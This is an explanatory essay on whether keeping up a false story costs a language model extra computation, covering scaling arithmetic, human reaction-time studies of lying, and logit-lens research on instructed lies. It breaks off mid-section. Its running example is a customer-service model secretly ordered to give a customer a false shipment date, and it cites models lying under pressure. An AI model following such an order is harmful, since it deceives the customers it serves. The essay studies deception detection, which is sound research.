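# Does Keeping Up a False Story Cost a Language Model Extra Computation?

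## What would count as a lie costing a language model computation?

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. They can make false statements on questions they otherwise answer correctly, with or without an instruction to do so. Psychologists have long held that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth, and that the effort can show. Researchers ask whether anything comparable happens in language models. The question arises most clearly when a model has to keep one false story consistent over a whole conversation.

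Suppose a freight company tells its customer-service model, in a briefing the customer can't see, that a shipment left the warehouse on Thursday. The briefing also includes an order to insist that it left on Tuesday. The customer asks when the shipment left, and the model answers Tuesday. The customer then asks which day the driver signed for it, why the tracking page shows nothing before Friday, and whether it will arrive on Saturday if the trip takes four days. Each answer has to fit Tuesday, while the text the model is processing still contains the true date. A second copy of the model gets the same questions and the same briefing without the order, so it can answer from the record. Does the first copy do more computing than the second?

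Whether a lie takes a language model more computing depends on what "more computing" means. On the most literal reading, the answer is close to trivial.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. It chooses the next token by running the text through a series of layers, which are repeated blocks of arithmetic. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and begins the next forward pass. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) measured small models with 24 to 32 layers and a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens.

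Between layers the network holds a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state: 1,536 numbers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3,584 in one with 7 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards.) Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the update at each layer as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $m$ comes from a block that works on that token alone, and $a$ comes from attention, which compares the token with every earlier one and copies in information from those that match. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

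In the freight case, when the model is about to write a day of the week, it can use the record ("Thursday"), the order ("insist on Tuesday") and its own earlier answers only through attention to the earlier text. The network stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

Many current models also work through the problem in a written reasoning trace before giving the visible answer. The freight model's trace might read, "The record has Thursday, the instructions require Tuesday, four days from Tuesday is Saturday, so confirm Saturday." Like any other token, each reasoning token takes a forward pass, and the model can attend to it when generating later tokens.

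### Why a false token costs the same as a true one

In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass. Jared Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the number of operations per token as

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

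where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n_{\text{layer}}$ the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the context and $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of a hidden state. The first term is the fixed work of running the network. The second is the work of attending to earlier text. Nothing in either term depends on what the text means, let alone on whether it is true.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first term is 16 billion operations per token, whether the model writes "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

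The attention term is small in a conversation of ordinary length. For a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common shape at this size, the formula gives about 0.26 billion operations per token with 1,000 tokens of context, under 2 percent of the fixed work. That figure is an average over the text, and early tokens have few tokens before them to attend to. The newest token attends to the whole conversation and needs about twice as many operations, or about 3 percent of the fixed work. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives a rule of thumb that attention takes more operations than the rest of the model once the context is longer than eight times the hidden state, which here means about 33,000 tokens. In an example from *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), a 405-billion-parameter model reads a million tokens,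 and attention accounts for about five times as many operations as everything else.

So later turns of a long conversation take more computation per token than early ones. This is also true of honest conversations, and two conversations of equal length take the same computation at every turn. An instruction to lie does make the prompt longer. Sixty extra tokens of instruction add about 31 million operations, or 0.2 percent, to each later token of the 8-billion-parameter model, but an instruction of the same length to answer in rhyme would add exactly as much.

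Total computation grows with the number of tokens. A 200-token reasoning trace takes about 3.2 trillion operations on this model, and a 400-token trace takes about 6.4 trillion, or slightly more when attention to the longer text is included. If lying makes a model write longer traces, then lying takes more computation in the most literal sense. In a standard network, it is hard to see how else a lie could raise the total by much.

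Some designs do more work for some tokens than for others. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks in each layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router usually picks a fixed number, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every token then still gets the same number of expert operations however hard it is. But in LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan, the router can also pick experts that return their input unchanged and so require no computation. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that each token uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, 27 billion on average. At two operations per parameter, that is about 37 to 63 billion operations per token.

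Early exit is the other exception. Jaber and Jaber (2026) complain in *TIDE* that the word "the" normally goes through the same 32 layers as a step in a mathematical derivation. An early-exit system skips the remaining layers once a middle layer's prediction looks good enough. How often it can do so varies widely with the kind of text. Jerry Kaplan found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96 percent of tokens could exit at half depth on arithmetic word problems, but only 8 percent could on explanations written in Chinese. In a model with early exit, a lie could therefore take more operations per token than a true statement. A test for this would have to hold language, format and subject fixed, since these alone could outweigh any effect of lying.

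### Five senses of cost

"Cost" can stand for at least five measurable things, and they don't have to move together.

| Sense of cost | What it measures | Can it differ between a lie and a truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | Arithmetic in one forward pass | Not in a standard network with contexts of equal length; yes with early exit or variable routing |
| Number of tokens | Length of the reasoning trace and the visible answer | Yes, and total arithmetic grows almost in proportion |
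| Settling depth | How late in the layers the prediction reaches its final form | Yes, with the same arithmetic |
| Response time | Seconds from question to answer | Yes, mainly through the number of tokens, though hardware and server load also move it |
| Errors and contradictions | Answers that are wrong for the task or clash with earlier ones | Yes, with the same arithmetic |

If lying differed from telling the truth in any of the first three ways, that difference would be a signature of lying in the model's computation. Response time is an external sign of such a difference, and errors may result from it.

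Settling depth is the least familiar of the five. Its basis is the logit lens, a method that takes a middle layer's hidden state and turns it into the next-token prediction the network would give if it stopped there. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare the prediction $p_{t,l}$ at each layer $l$ with the final prediction $p_{t,L}$. Their yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The settling depth of token $t$ is the first layer at which the smallest distance so far drops to a threshold $g$:

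$$c_t = \min\{\,l : \min_{j \le l} \mathrm{JSD}(p_{t,L}\,\|\,p_{t,j}) \le g\,\}$$

With $g$ at 0.5, they count a token as "deep-thinking" if it settles only in about the last 15 percent of layers (layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model). If the middle layers in the freight case favoured "Thursday" at the crucial position and "Tuesday" overtook it near the top, the lie would settle late.

Late settling may not count as extra computation, because the network runs every layer no matter when it settles. Chen and colleagues assume that continued revision in late layers reflects effort. To test whether it tracks success, they took answers from eight model variants on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, sorted them into five bins, and compared the bins' accuracy. On average, accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the share of deep-thinking tokens and at −0.59 with the length of the trace.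 This is decent evidence that settling depth tracks something about how the model handles a problem. The opposite signs also mean that a longer trace need not have a larger share of deep-thinking tokens, so a finding that lies take more tokens would not imply that they settle later, and vice versa.

Middle-layer predictions also call for caution, because a prediction can look finished well before the network has done everything the answer needs. In Jerry Kaplan's early-exit tests, three models each got sixty arithmetic problems right when all their layers ran. When they could stop halfway, they got between 10 and 28 right, even though this was the configuration whose early tokens best matched what the full network would plausibly have written.

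In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" settled in late layers when it first appeared and in earlier layers when the model wrote it again. If this single example reflects a general pattern, a false "Tuesday" might need more layers the first time and fewer afterwards, because the model can copy it from its own earlier answer. In a story that goes on for many turns, questions that need new invention, such as who signed and when, would then be the place to look for continuing extra computation.

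Words like "effort" can blur the distinction between extra work and different work. Huan and colleagues write that models "steal compute" to form lies, at fixed formatting tokens between the question and the answer. But the model runs those forward passes whether or not it then lies. Using them differently may well be a signature of lying, but it doesn't add computation.

Errors also belong on the list because a standard network, unlike a person, can't slow down within a token when a task is hard. It can only write more tokens before answering, if its format allows a trace, or do worse with the passes it has. If a model must answer at once, the difficulty of keeping up a false story might therefore appear only as mistakes, such as a loading date of Wednesday for a truck that supposedly left on Tuesday, while the operation count stays normal.

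### What makes a false answer a lie

We also need a way to tell lies from other false answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add a condition about intent. They say a model lies when its statement $S$ differs from its belief $B$ and it intends the receiver to accept $S$ as true.

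The hard part is establishing what the model believes, and both groups do this by asking it. Ren and colleagues put a question to the model three times with no pressure to lie. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions, and if the answers disagree they record no belief and hence no lie. Then they compare the belief with what the model states under pressure. As a check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to lift the pressure, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases. They do not check intent in this way, but infer it from the scenarios, which are written so that a false statement would mislead somebody.

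For practical purposes, a lie is a false answer from a model that gives the true answer when asked neutrally. An instructed lie is one the prompt instructs the model to tell, as in the freight case. A spontaneous lie is one the model tells without being instructed to, because the situation rewards it or because training left it with a tendency to lie. A sustained falsehood is a false claim that later answers in the same conversation have to stay consistent with.

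Meeting this definition shows that the model can produce the truth in one context, but it is little evidence that the truth is active inside the network when the model gives the false answer. This matters if lying takes extra computation because the network has to represent the truth and then override it. Several similar behaviors look like lies from the outside but might not require that extra computation.

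Plain error is the easiest to rule out. If the model misreads the briefing and would answer "Tuesday" even without being ordered to, it has no known truth to override. Huan and colleagues separate error from lying by asking the same factual questions plainly and with an incentive or order to lie. They count false answers to the plain questions as hallucination (unintended falsehood), and false answers under the order as lying when the model knows the correct answer.

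Role-play is harder to classify. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a case from Ren and colleagues' benchmark in which the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The benchmark would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than an actor is. The same doubt applies to the freight case, which also supplies its facts privately in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists "situation-provided facts" as one of the benchmark's regular categories, along with "doubling down", where the model has to stand by a falsehood it has already told.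 If the freight model treats its briefing as a script, a longer trace might come from playing a part rather than from lying.

Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They interpreted this as a real change of belief, which would make the claim false but sincere. They also describe conditioned reflexes, such as a model that learned in training to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model may give a wrong answer without having to suppress the right one.

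The last relative of lying is indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Indifference is an attractive control because it can produce falsehood without suppression, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the roles of truth-teller, liar and someone who speaks "without regard" for truth, on the same 210 multiple-choice questions. Its version of indifference is narrower than Frankfurt's, with no hidden agenda and no attempt to conceal the carelessness, but it was still hard to induce. Picking blindly among the four options would be right 25 percent of the time, while the three models in the indifferent role were right 12, 41 and 76 percent of the time. The control is unreliable because the 12 percent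 looks a lot like lying and the 76 percent looks a lot like mostly telling the truth.

### Why the same question needs both answers

A question's difficulty is likely to affect how much computation a model uses far more than whether the model lies. If a model lies about freight schedules and tells the truth about capital cities, a longer trace on the freight questions doesn't show that lying takes more computation. To control for difficulty, Cooney and colleagues run each trivia question twice, once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with one that induces a lie. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of their lie-inducing prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie when challenged, which makes them similar to the freight case.

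Pairing controls for the question, but the prompts still differ. "Always say what is false" is a stranger instruction than "always say what is true", and a model may use tokens working out what it requires. There is also usually one true answer and many false ones, so a model that lies has to choose which false answer to give.

The freight example allows a tighter comparison. Two versions of the prompt give the same order to insist on Tuesday, but in the record, the shipment left on Thursday in one version and on Tuesday in the other. The instruction, prompt length and required answer are the same, but the answer is false in the first version and true in the second. However, the lying version contains two conflicting days and the honest version only one, and conflicting text might be harder to process whether or not the model is lying. A third version could control for this by having the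 shipment leave on Tuesday while the briefing also mentions an earlier, cancelled plan for Thursday. If the false "Tuesday" still took more tokens or settled later than the true "Tuesday" in this third version, the difference would be much harder to attribute to anything except the lie.

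## Does lying cost people mental effort?

A human clerk in the freight model's place, who knows that the shipment left on Thursday but has orders from the boss to say Tuesday, seems to have a harder job than a colleague who can just read out the record. Psychologists have built a theory on that intuition.

For most of the history of lie detection, people looked for signs of nervousness rather than mental effort. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) traces this approach back to China around 1000 BC, where suspects had to chew dried rice and spit it out, on the theory that fear dries the mouth. But honest suspects may also be afraid that they won't be believed. The newer theory, that lying takes mental effort, doesn't assume that the liar feels anything, so it makes sense to ask whether it could apply to a machine.

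### The theory, step by step

When the customer asks for the date, the clerk automatically thinks of the true answer, Thursday. The clerk has to hold it back but still remember it, to avoid details that would give it away. The clerk then needs a false answer. The boss has supplied "Tuesday" but not the name of whoever signed for the goods, so the clerk has to invent one that fits what the clerk has already said and what the customer may already know. While doing this, the clerk also has to keep an even voice and listen for signs of doubt.

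These steps add to the clerk's cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory and attention control. Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal proposed an early version of the theory in 1981. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (2012) uses it to explain that liars pause before they speak because the extra load "leaks" into their behavior. Aldert Vrij and others later developed the idea for use in interviews.

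Walczyk and colleagues (2014) give the most detailed account, which divides lying into four stages. The truth first becomes active in memory. The person then decides whether and how to alter it, constructs the lie, and tells it. Suchotzki and colleagues explain that each stage can add mental load, but how much depends on the situation. Lying should be harder when the true answer is deeply entrenched and easier when the liar has rehearsed. In some situations, telling the truth might even be harder than lying.

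Some direct evidence supports the theory. People report that lying feels more demanding, and brain scans show more activity during lies in frontal regions that are also active in other complex tasks. However, researchers have mostly measured time.

### How much longer a lie takes

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants in all. Every participant both lied and told the truth at a computer, and each study had at least 20 lie trials and 20 truth trials. The studies used four types of test.

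| Test | What participants do | Average extra time for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed Information Test | Deny recognizing a series of items, a few of which they do recognize, such as details of a staged crime | 49 ms |
| Differentiation of Deception | Lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another | 106 ms |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | Sort statements with two keys, in one block pairing a true event from their own life with false statements | 149 ms |
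| Sheffield Lie Test | Lie or tell the truth about the same items, depending on a cue such as the color of the text | 180 ms |

Overall, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than true answers. Of the four tests, the Sheffield test showed the longest delay. In that test, people give both a true and a false answer to the same question, so the delay can't be explained only by people lying about harder questions.

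The standardized effect was $d = 1.26$, or 1.05 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. Both are large by the usual conventions, but it is easy to misread what they mean. The calculation behind them is

$$d = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{lie}} - \bar{t}_{\text{truth}}}{s_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the spread, from person to person, of the difference between someone's average lie and average truth. If those differences follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 1.05 means that about 85 percent of people are slower on average when they lie. It doesn't mean that anyone could pick out 85 percent of individual lies, since the averaging has already removed most of the variation between one answer and the next.

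None of the 114 studies found that truths took significantly longer than lies. Suchotzki and colleagues excluded a 115th study that did, by an enormous margin ($d = -6.9$). In that study, participants told the truth by giving a rare "yes" and lied by giving a very common "no", so the comparison mixed up honesty with how often people pressed each button. Excluding it was reasonable, since this flaw could outweigh any effect of lying.

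The delay also shrinks when liars try to hide it. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by answering more slowly when telling the truth. The effect fell to $d = 0.13$, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nine of those studies used the association test, where people lie and tell the truth in separate blocks. They can apply one strategy to a whole block, so the result may exaggerate how easy the other tests are to beat. Still, the delay was also smaller when participants were only told to lie convincingly, without coaching.

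The delay is hard to find outside the laboratory tests. Two earlier meta-analyses of interview studies found differences in response time of only $d = 0.02$ and $d = 0.13$. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small differences to poor measurement, since researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and didn't tell people to hurry. That may well explain why the interview studies didn't detect a gap of a tenth of a second, but it also means that the gap is small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary conversation.

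More precise timing doesn't always show that lying takes longer. *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013) recorded button presses after a staged theft and found no difference in timing between true and false answers about it, though only about 17 people took part. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found the reverse in a realistic scenario. People answered faster on the questions they had to lie about, while a control group with nothing to hide answered all the questions equally quickly. Their paper, *Jumping the gun*, points out that questions at a security checkpoint are short and personal ("Did you pack your own bag?"), whereas laboratory participants often lie about arbitrary things on a screen. People who expect a question they will have to lie about may prepare their answer in advance.

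### Holding back the truth and picking a lie

The total delay doesn't show which step in the theory causes it. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the steps with a simple task. Participants saw a colored square on a screen and either said its color aloud or named a different one.

In the first experiment by Williams and colleagues, squares were either red or blue, so a person lying about a red square could only say "blue". Participants didn't have to invent an answer, and on most trials they were instructed whether to lie. Lies still took 823 milliseconds, compared with 759 for truths. The researchers attribute the 64-millisecond difference to the need to suppress the true color.

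Adding a third color gave liars a choice between two false answers. Truthful answers took about 810 milliseconds on average with either two or three colors, but the average lie slowed from 866 to 937 milliseconds, so the gap grew from 53 to 129 milliseconds. A fourth color, tested on a new group, made no clear further difference. People seem to be slowed by having to choose at all, rather than by checking each possible answer in turn. A final experiment supports this, as lies were about 50 milliseconds faster when a rule against using one color as a lie left only one false answer than when two were available.

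These results suggest that the clerk should need less mental effort to say "Tuesday", as ordered, than to say who signed, since the clerk has to come up with the name. The colored-square experiments are very different from real deception, because nobody believed the false answers or was supposed to. They measure the effort of saying something other than the obvious true answer, which is probably part of the effort of every lie but can't be all of it.

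In another experiment, Duran and colleagues (2010) tracked participants' arms as they pointed a game controller at a true or false answer. Suchotzki and colleagues report that when participants lied, their arms at first strayed further toward the true answer. This is the closest human parallel to a network whose middle layers favor "Thursday" before later layers switch to "Tuesday." Researchers still disagree about whether people actively suppress the truth or whether the two answers just compete.

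Williams and colleagues also let participants choose whether to lie, which shrank the gap in response time between lying and telling the truth. In the two-color experiment, the gap was 64 milliseconds when participants were told whether to lie and a negligible 3 milliseconds when they chose. In a second version with better reminders, it fell from 94 milliseconds to 62. The gap shrank mainly because participants took longer to tell the truth. Someone who has just considered lying has two answers in mind and must drop one, whether they lie or not. The great majority of laboratory lies are told on instruction, so the usual figures may overstate the mental effort of lies that people choose to tell.

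### Does a busy mind lie less?

If lying takes mental capacity, people with little capacity to spare should lie less. *Limited capacity to lie* (van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest, 2014) tested this on 173 people, who rolled a die three times under a cup, where nobody else could see it, while remembering a string of either two or eight letters. Just before they reported their rolls, they learned that they would be paid the value of the first roll in euros.

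Honest reports of a die roll should average 3.5. Among people with two letters to remember, reports of the paid roll averaged 4.24, and 27 percent claimed a six. Among those with eight letters, the average was 3.60, and only 10 percent claimed a six. The groups didn't differ on the unpaid rolls, where lying earned nothing. Eight letters were hard to remember, since only 59 percent of that group could repeat their string correctly, yet almost everyone remembered having seen all three rolls. These results fit well with the theory that lying takes mental effort.

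Later work doesn't support it as a general rule. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis and colleagues, 2019) combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. The experimenters had used memory tasks, time pressure, exhaustion and similar methods to make people rely on their first impulse. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, these methods raised the odds of lying by 46 percent. When the victim was a particular person, they had no clear effect overall, though the most precise of those studies found less lying. The dice experiment had an abstract victim, so it should have shown more lying under load, but it had the strongest shift toward honesty of all 73, with a very wide margin of error.

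Only seven of the 73 experiments behind the combined result used a memory task or similar load, while 30 relied on tiring people out. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, warn that this second method is now highly controversial and that its effects have been difficult to replicate. They also think people differ in whether they are honest or cheat by default. In brain-imaging studies they review, mostly honest people seemed to need mental control to cheat, while habitual cheaters seemed to need it to be honest.

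These experiments are compatible with the reaction-time results because they measure how often people decide to lie when they would gain from it, whereas the reaction-time tests measure how long a lie takes once someone has decided to tell it. A tired person could lie more often, because resisting temptation takes effort, and still find each lie harder to tell than the truth. Likewise, knowing how often a language model lies spontaneously doesn't help much in estimating how much computation each lie takes.

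### Making the liar's job harder

If lying takes up much of a person's mental capacity, an extra burden should cause more trouble for a liar than for someone telling the truth. An investigator can try to use this in an interview. They might ask for the story in reverse order, from the delivery back to the loading dock in the clerk's case, or give the person a second task to do while talking. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) groups these methods with encouraging people to say more and asking them unexpected questions. Its meta-analysis favored the approach, and several experiments had found that observers judged liars more accurately after reverse-order accounts or unexpected questions.

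The critics have a good case against the load technique in particular. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, combined 21 reaction-time studies with 792 participants to see whether load widens the gap between lies and truths. People told the truth faster than they lied with or without load, but load narrowed the gap slightly ($g = -0.18$, on a scale similar to $d$). *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* attributes this to load slowing down the truths. Telling the truth is quick because it is easy, and doing a second task at the same time makes it harder. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2020) also found that a heavy memory load made true and false responses more alike.

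Shalvi and colleagues report that Brimbal and colleagues (2023) failed to replicate the earlier successes of these interviews. They also cite a meta-analysis by Mac Giolla and Luke (2021) as evidence that adding mental load does not readily improve lie detection. These findings undermine the assumption that a liar is close to some limit while an honest person has capacity to spare, but they don't refute the basic finding that lies take longer. Reaction-time tests can't settle whether unexpected questions work, since such questions may catch liars simply because they haven't prepared an answer.

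### Rehearsed lies and mostly true stories

Preparation may be the most important limit on how much mental effort lying takes. Williams and colleagues cite a 1981 review in which liars were slower only when they hadn't rehearsed. A later meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying also found a significant delay only when people had no chance to prepare, and experiments that included a rehearsal period found smaller delays for rehearsed lies. Williams and colleagues suggest that if someone has to give the same false answer many times, the lie may become so closely tied to the question that the person almost "forgets" the truth. The person would then have little need to suppress the truth.

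Frequent lying may also make lying easier, even without rehearsal of a particular answer. Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) found that lies took less extra time in the Sheffield test when a larger share of the answers were lies. *When deception becomes easy* (2015) investigated why by comparing people who lied often, rarely or half the time. Overall, lies took 1,577 milliseconds and truths 1,410. On trials with a cue, lying slowed all three groups by a similar amount, so the differences between them came from the trials without one. One explanation is that people who rarely lie sometimes lose track of the instruction to lie unless a cue reminds them. If so, frequent lying helps people keep the goal in mind but doesn't remove the work of replacing the truth.

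Some experiments have found no benefit from practice or preparation. In *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005) had people judge true and false sentences, and found the same delay for lies however prepared people were to deceive. In *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution* (2024), the delay neither grew nor shrank systematically over the session. Suchotzki and colleagues also found no link between the number of trials in a study and the size of its effect. These results are easier to reconcile with the others if rehearsing a particular lie helps a lot but general practice at lying helps little, since people can't memorize a false answer to a sentence they haven't seen yet.

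That would matter for language models because training can repeat a particular falsehood far more often than any person could rehearse it. A model trained this way might be more like a person reciting a memorized alibi than one making up an excuse.

A lie can also take less effort when most of it is true. A clerk who changes only the day of a real shipment can still describe the real driver, route and cargo. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* says that lying burdens working memory when a person has no existing script and must come up with new ideas, so borrowing a true story should save much of that work. The color experiments support this, since liars took longer when they had to choose a false answer. But this is an inference from the theory and from very simple lies, not a measurement of the effort a mostly true story takes. It could also fail in a case like the clerk's, where one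 changed date affects every later date in the story.

### Single answers and long stories

Avoiding contradictions is part of the theory, but nearly all of the measurements above concern single answers and hardly require it. In the 114 studies that Suchotzki and colleagues combined, participants responded to one item at a time, and a false answer seldom constrained the next. Someone who called a red square "blue" could call the next red square "green" without contradicting anything. In the dice experiment, participants reported only three numbers.

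Interviews come closer to a sustained falsehood, because the person has to give a connected account and defend it. But response times in interviews show almost no difference, and researchers disagree about the benefit of extra load. Even an interview usually produces a judgment of the whole account, rather than a measure of whether the liar worked harder on the tenth question than on the first. Shalvi and colleagues list as an open question whether findings from people tested alone extend to live, two-way exchanges.

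According to the theory, a long story could get either harder or easier to keep up. Each new answer should add to the load because later answers must fit it, but repeating the story is also practice, which should make it easier. By the tenth call of the day, the clerk may say "Tuesday" without thinking, yet still struggle to answer when a customer asks why the driver's signature is dated Friday.

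## Does a false answer form differently inside the network?

In the human theory of lying, the true answer comes to mind first and the liar has to hold it back. Reaction times are only indirect evidence for this, because nobody can observe an answer forming in a person's mind. Researchers can come close to doing that in a language model. If the freight model retrieves "Thursday" and then replaces it with "Tuesday", its middle layers may show the switch.

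### Measuring an unfinished prediction

Applied to a 32-layer model, the logit lens yields 32 predictions for every token, one from each layer. Two numbers are useful for comparing them. The first is entropy, which measures how widely layer $l$ spreads its probability $p_l(x)$ over the possible tokens $x$:

$$H(p_l) = -\sum_x p_l(x)\,\log_2 p_l(x)$$

A layer that puts everything on one token has an entropy of zero, and one split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. The other number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the layer's prediction still is from the prediction $p_L$ of the last layer:

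$$D(p_l \,\|\, p_L) = \sum_x p_l(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p_l(x)}{p_L(x)}$$

It is zero when the two predictions are identical. Here are some invented numbers for the freight case, with only three days possible:

| Prediction | Thursday | Tuesday | Friday | Entropy (bits) | KL to final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest copy, layer 16 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Honest copy, last layer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0 |
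| Lying copy, layer 16 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.94 |
| Lying copy, last layer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0 |

At layer 16 the lying copy is much further from its final answer, mainly because half of its probability is still on Thursday.

Entropy and KL divergence don't have to move together, because a lie can have high entropy without settling late. Suppose the model were told only to lie about the day, and by layer 16 it had spread its prediction evenly over the six false days and didn't change it afterward. The entropy would be high, at 2.58 bits, but the KL divergence would be zero.

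### True answers settle in earlier layers

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) ran the first direct test of the human theory with these measures in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*. They gave zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, unfinished factual statements and told it to complete them either truthfully or falsely. They kept only the statements it completed correctly when told to be truthful and falsely when told to lie. They then applied the logit lens at the last token before the answer, such as the "is" before "Paris" or "Rome".

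When the model told the truth, the probability of the token it chose rose in earlier layers and ended up higher than when it lied. Entropy was also lower from the middle layers onward. The KL divergence started higher for truths than for lies, but fell sooner and faster. Dombrowski and Corlouer found the same pattern in two Llama chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with differently worded instructions. They also found it using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that trains a small correction for each layer.

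The gap was larger on statements about cities and much smaller on FreebaseStatements, a set adapted from trivia questions. The model gave far fewer correct answers on that set even when it wasn't lying, so the gap may have been smaller because the model was less certain of the truth. That explanation would fit the human theory, since a weak memory of the truth should need less suppressing. But the gap would also shrink if lies settled at the same depth on every dataset and only truths settled later on hard questions.

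The study was exploratory. It plotted medians and quartiles and ran no hypothesis tests, so the agreement between models is reassuring, but we can't use it to estimate how reliably a single lie settles later than a single truth.

### Are there just more ways to be wrong?

Dombrowski and Corlouer raise an alternative explanation themselves. France has many cities besides its capital, so a model told to lie about its capital may spread its prediction over several of them. That would raise entropy even if the model suppressed nothing.

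This probably explains a good part of the entropy result. It also fits the odd start of the KL curves. Early layers make vague predictions, which are further from a sharp final answer than from a broad one, so truths should start further away than lies. It is less clear why many possible false answers would make lies converge later. Perhaps choosing a suitable false answer takes more layers, just as choosing a false color took people more time. But in the human theory, that choice is part of the work of lying.

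A cleaner test allows only two answers, so there is exactly one way to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) did this with models that were supposed to answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. It worded the order to deceive at five strengths, from a hint to the strongest possible command. As the order grew stronger, the average entropy of answers to rivals fell from 0.490 to 0.468, 0.324, 0.305 and 0.283. Part of the drop may come from weak orders that left it unclear whether to lie at all. These figures are for final answers, not middle layers, so they don't test whether lies settle late in the network, but they do show that the entropy of lies can vary.

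In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) also used two answers, asking models to label statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, neutral or deceptive prompt. For every layer, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the hidden state. Probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B under all three prompts.

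That looks like bad news for the claim that lies settle later, but I think the contradiction is only apparent.

With only two options, a lie is the truth reversed, so a probe trained on lying runs can score perfectly by detecting the truth and swapping the labels, even if the lie forms much later. Long and colleagues interpret their result similarly, suggesting that the middle layers preserve the truth and later layers switch the output. Gemma also still labeled 44 percent of negated statements correctly when told to be deceptive, so many answers in that condition weren't lies. A two-answer version of the KL comparison would be more informative.

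### Assembling a lie before the answer starts

Huan and colleagues looked slightly earlier, at the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens at each position. At the question mark, late layers predicted "Canberra" with low entropy. At a formatting token soon after, the prediction was spread over New York, Sydney and Perth. At the last position before the answer, it was "Melbourne". At the earlier positions, the last layer predicted the next formatting token instead, so these candidate answers never appeared in the text.

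Huan and colleagues also saw this rehearsal before true answers, so it isn't specific to lying. Their stronger evidence comes from a test on 200 prompts, in which they zeroed the output of the blocks that process each token separately. They did this only at the formatting tokens, five layers at a time. In roughly the first 15 layers, it sharply reduced lying, and the model often told the truth instead. It had little effect on true answers.

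By blocking attention between particular tokens, they could also trace the order of events:

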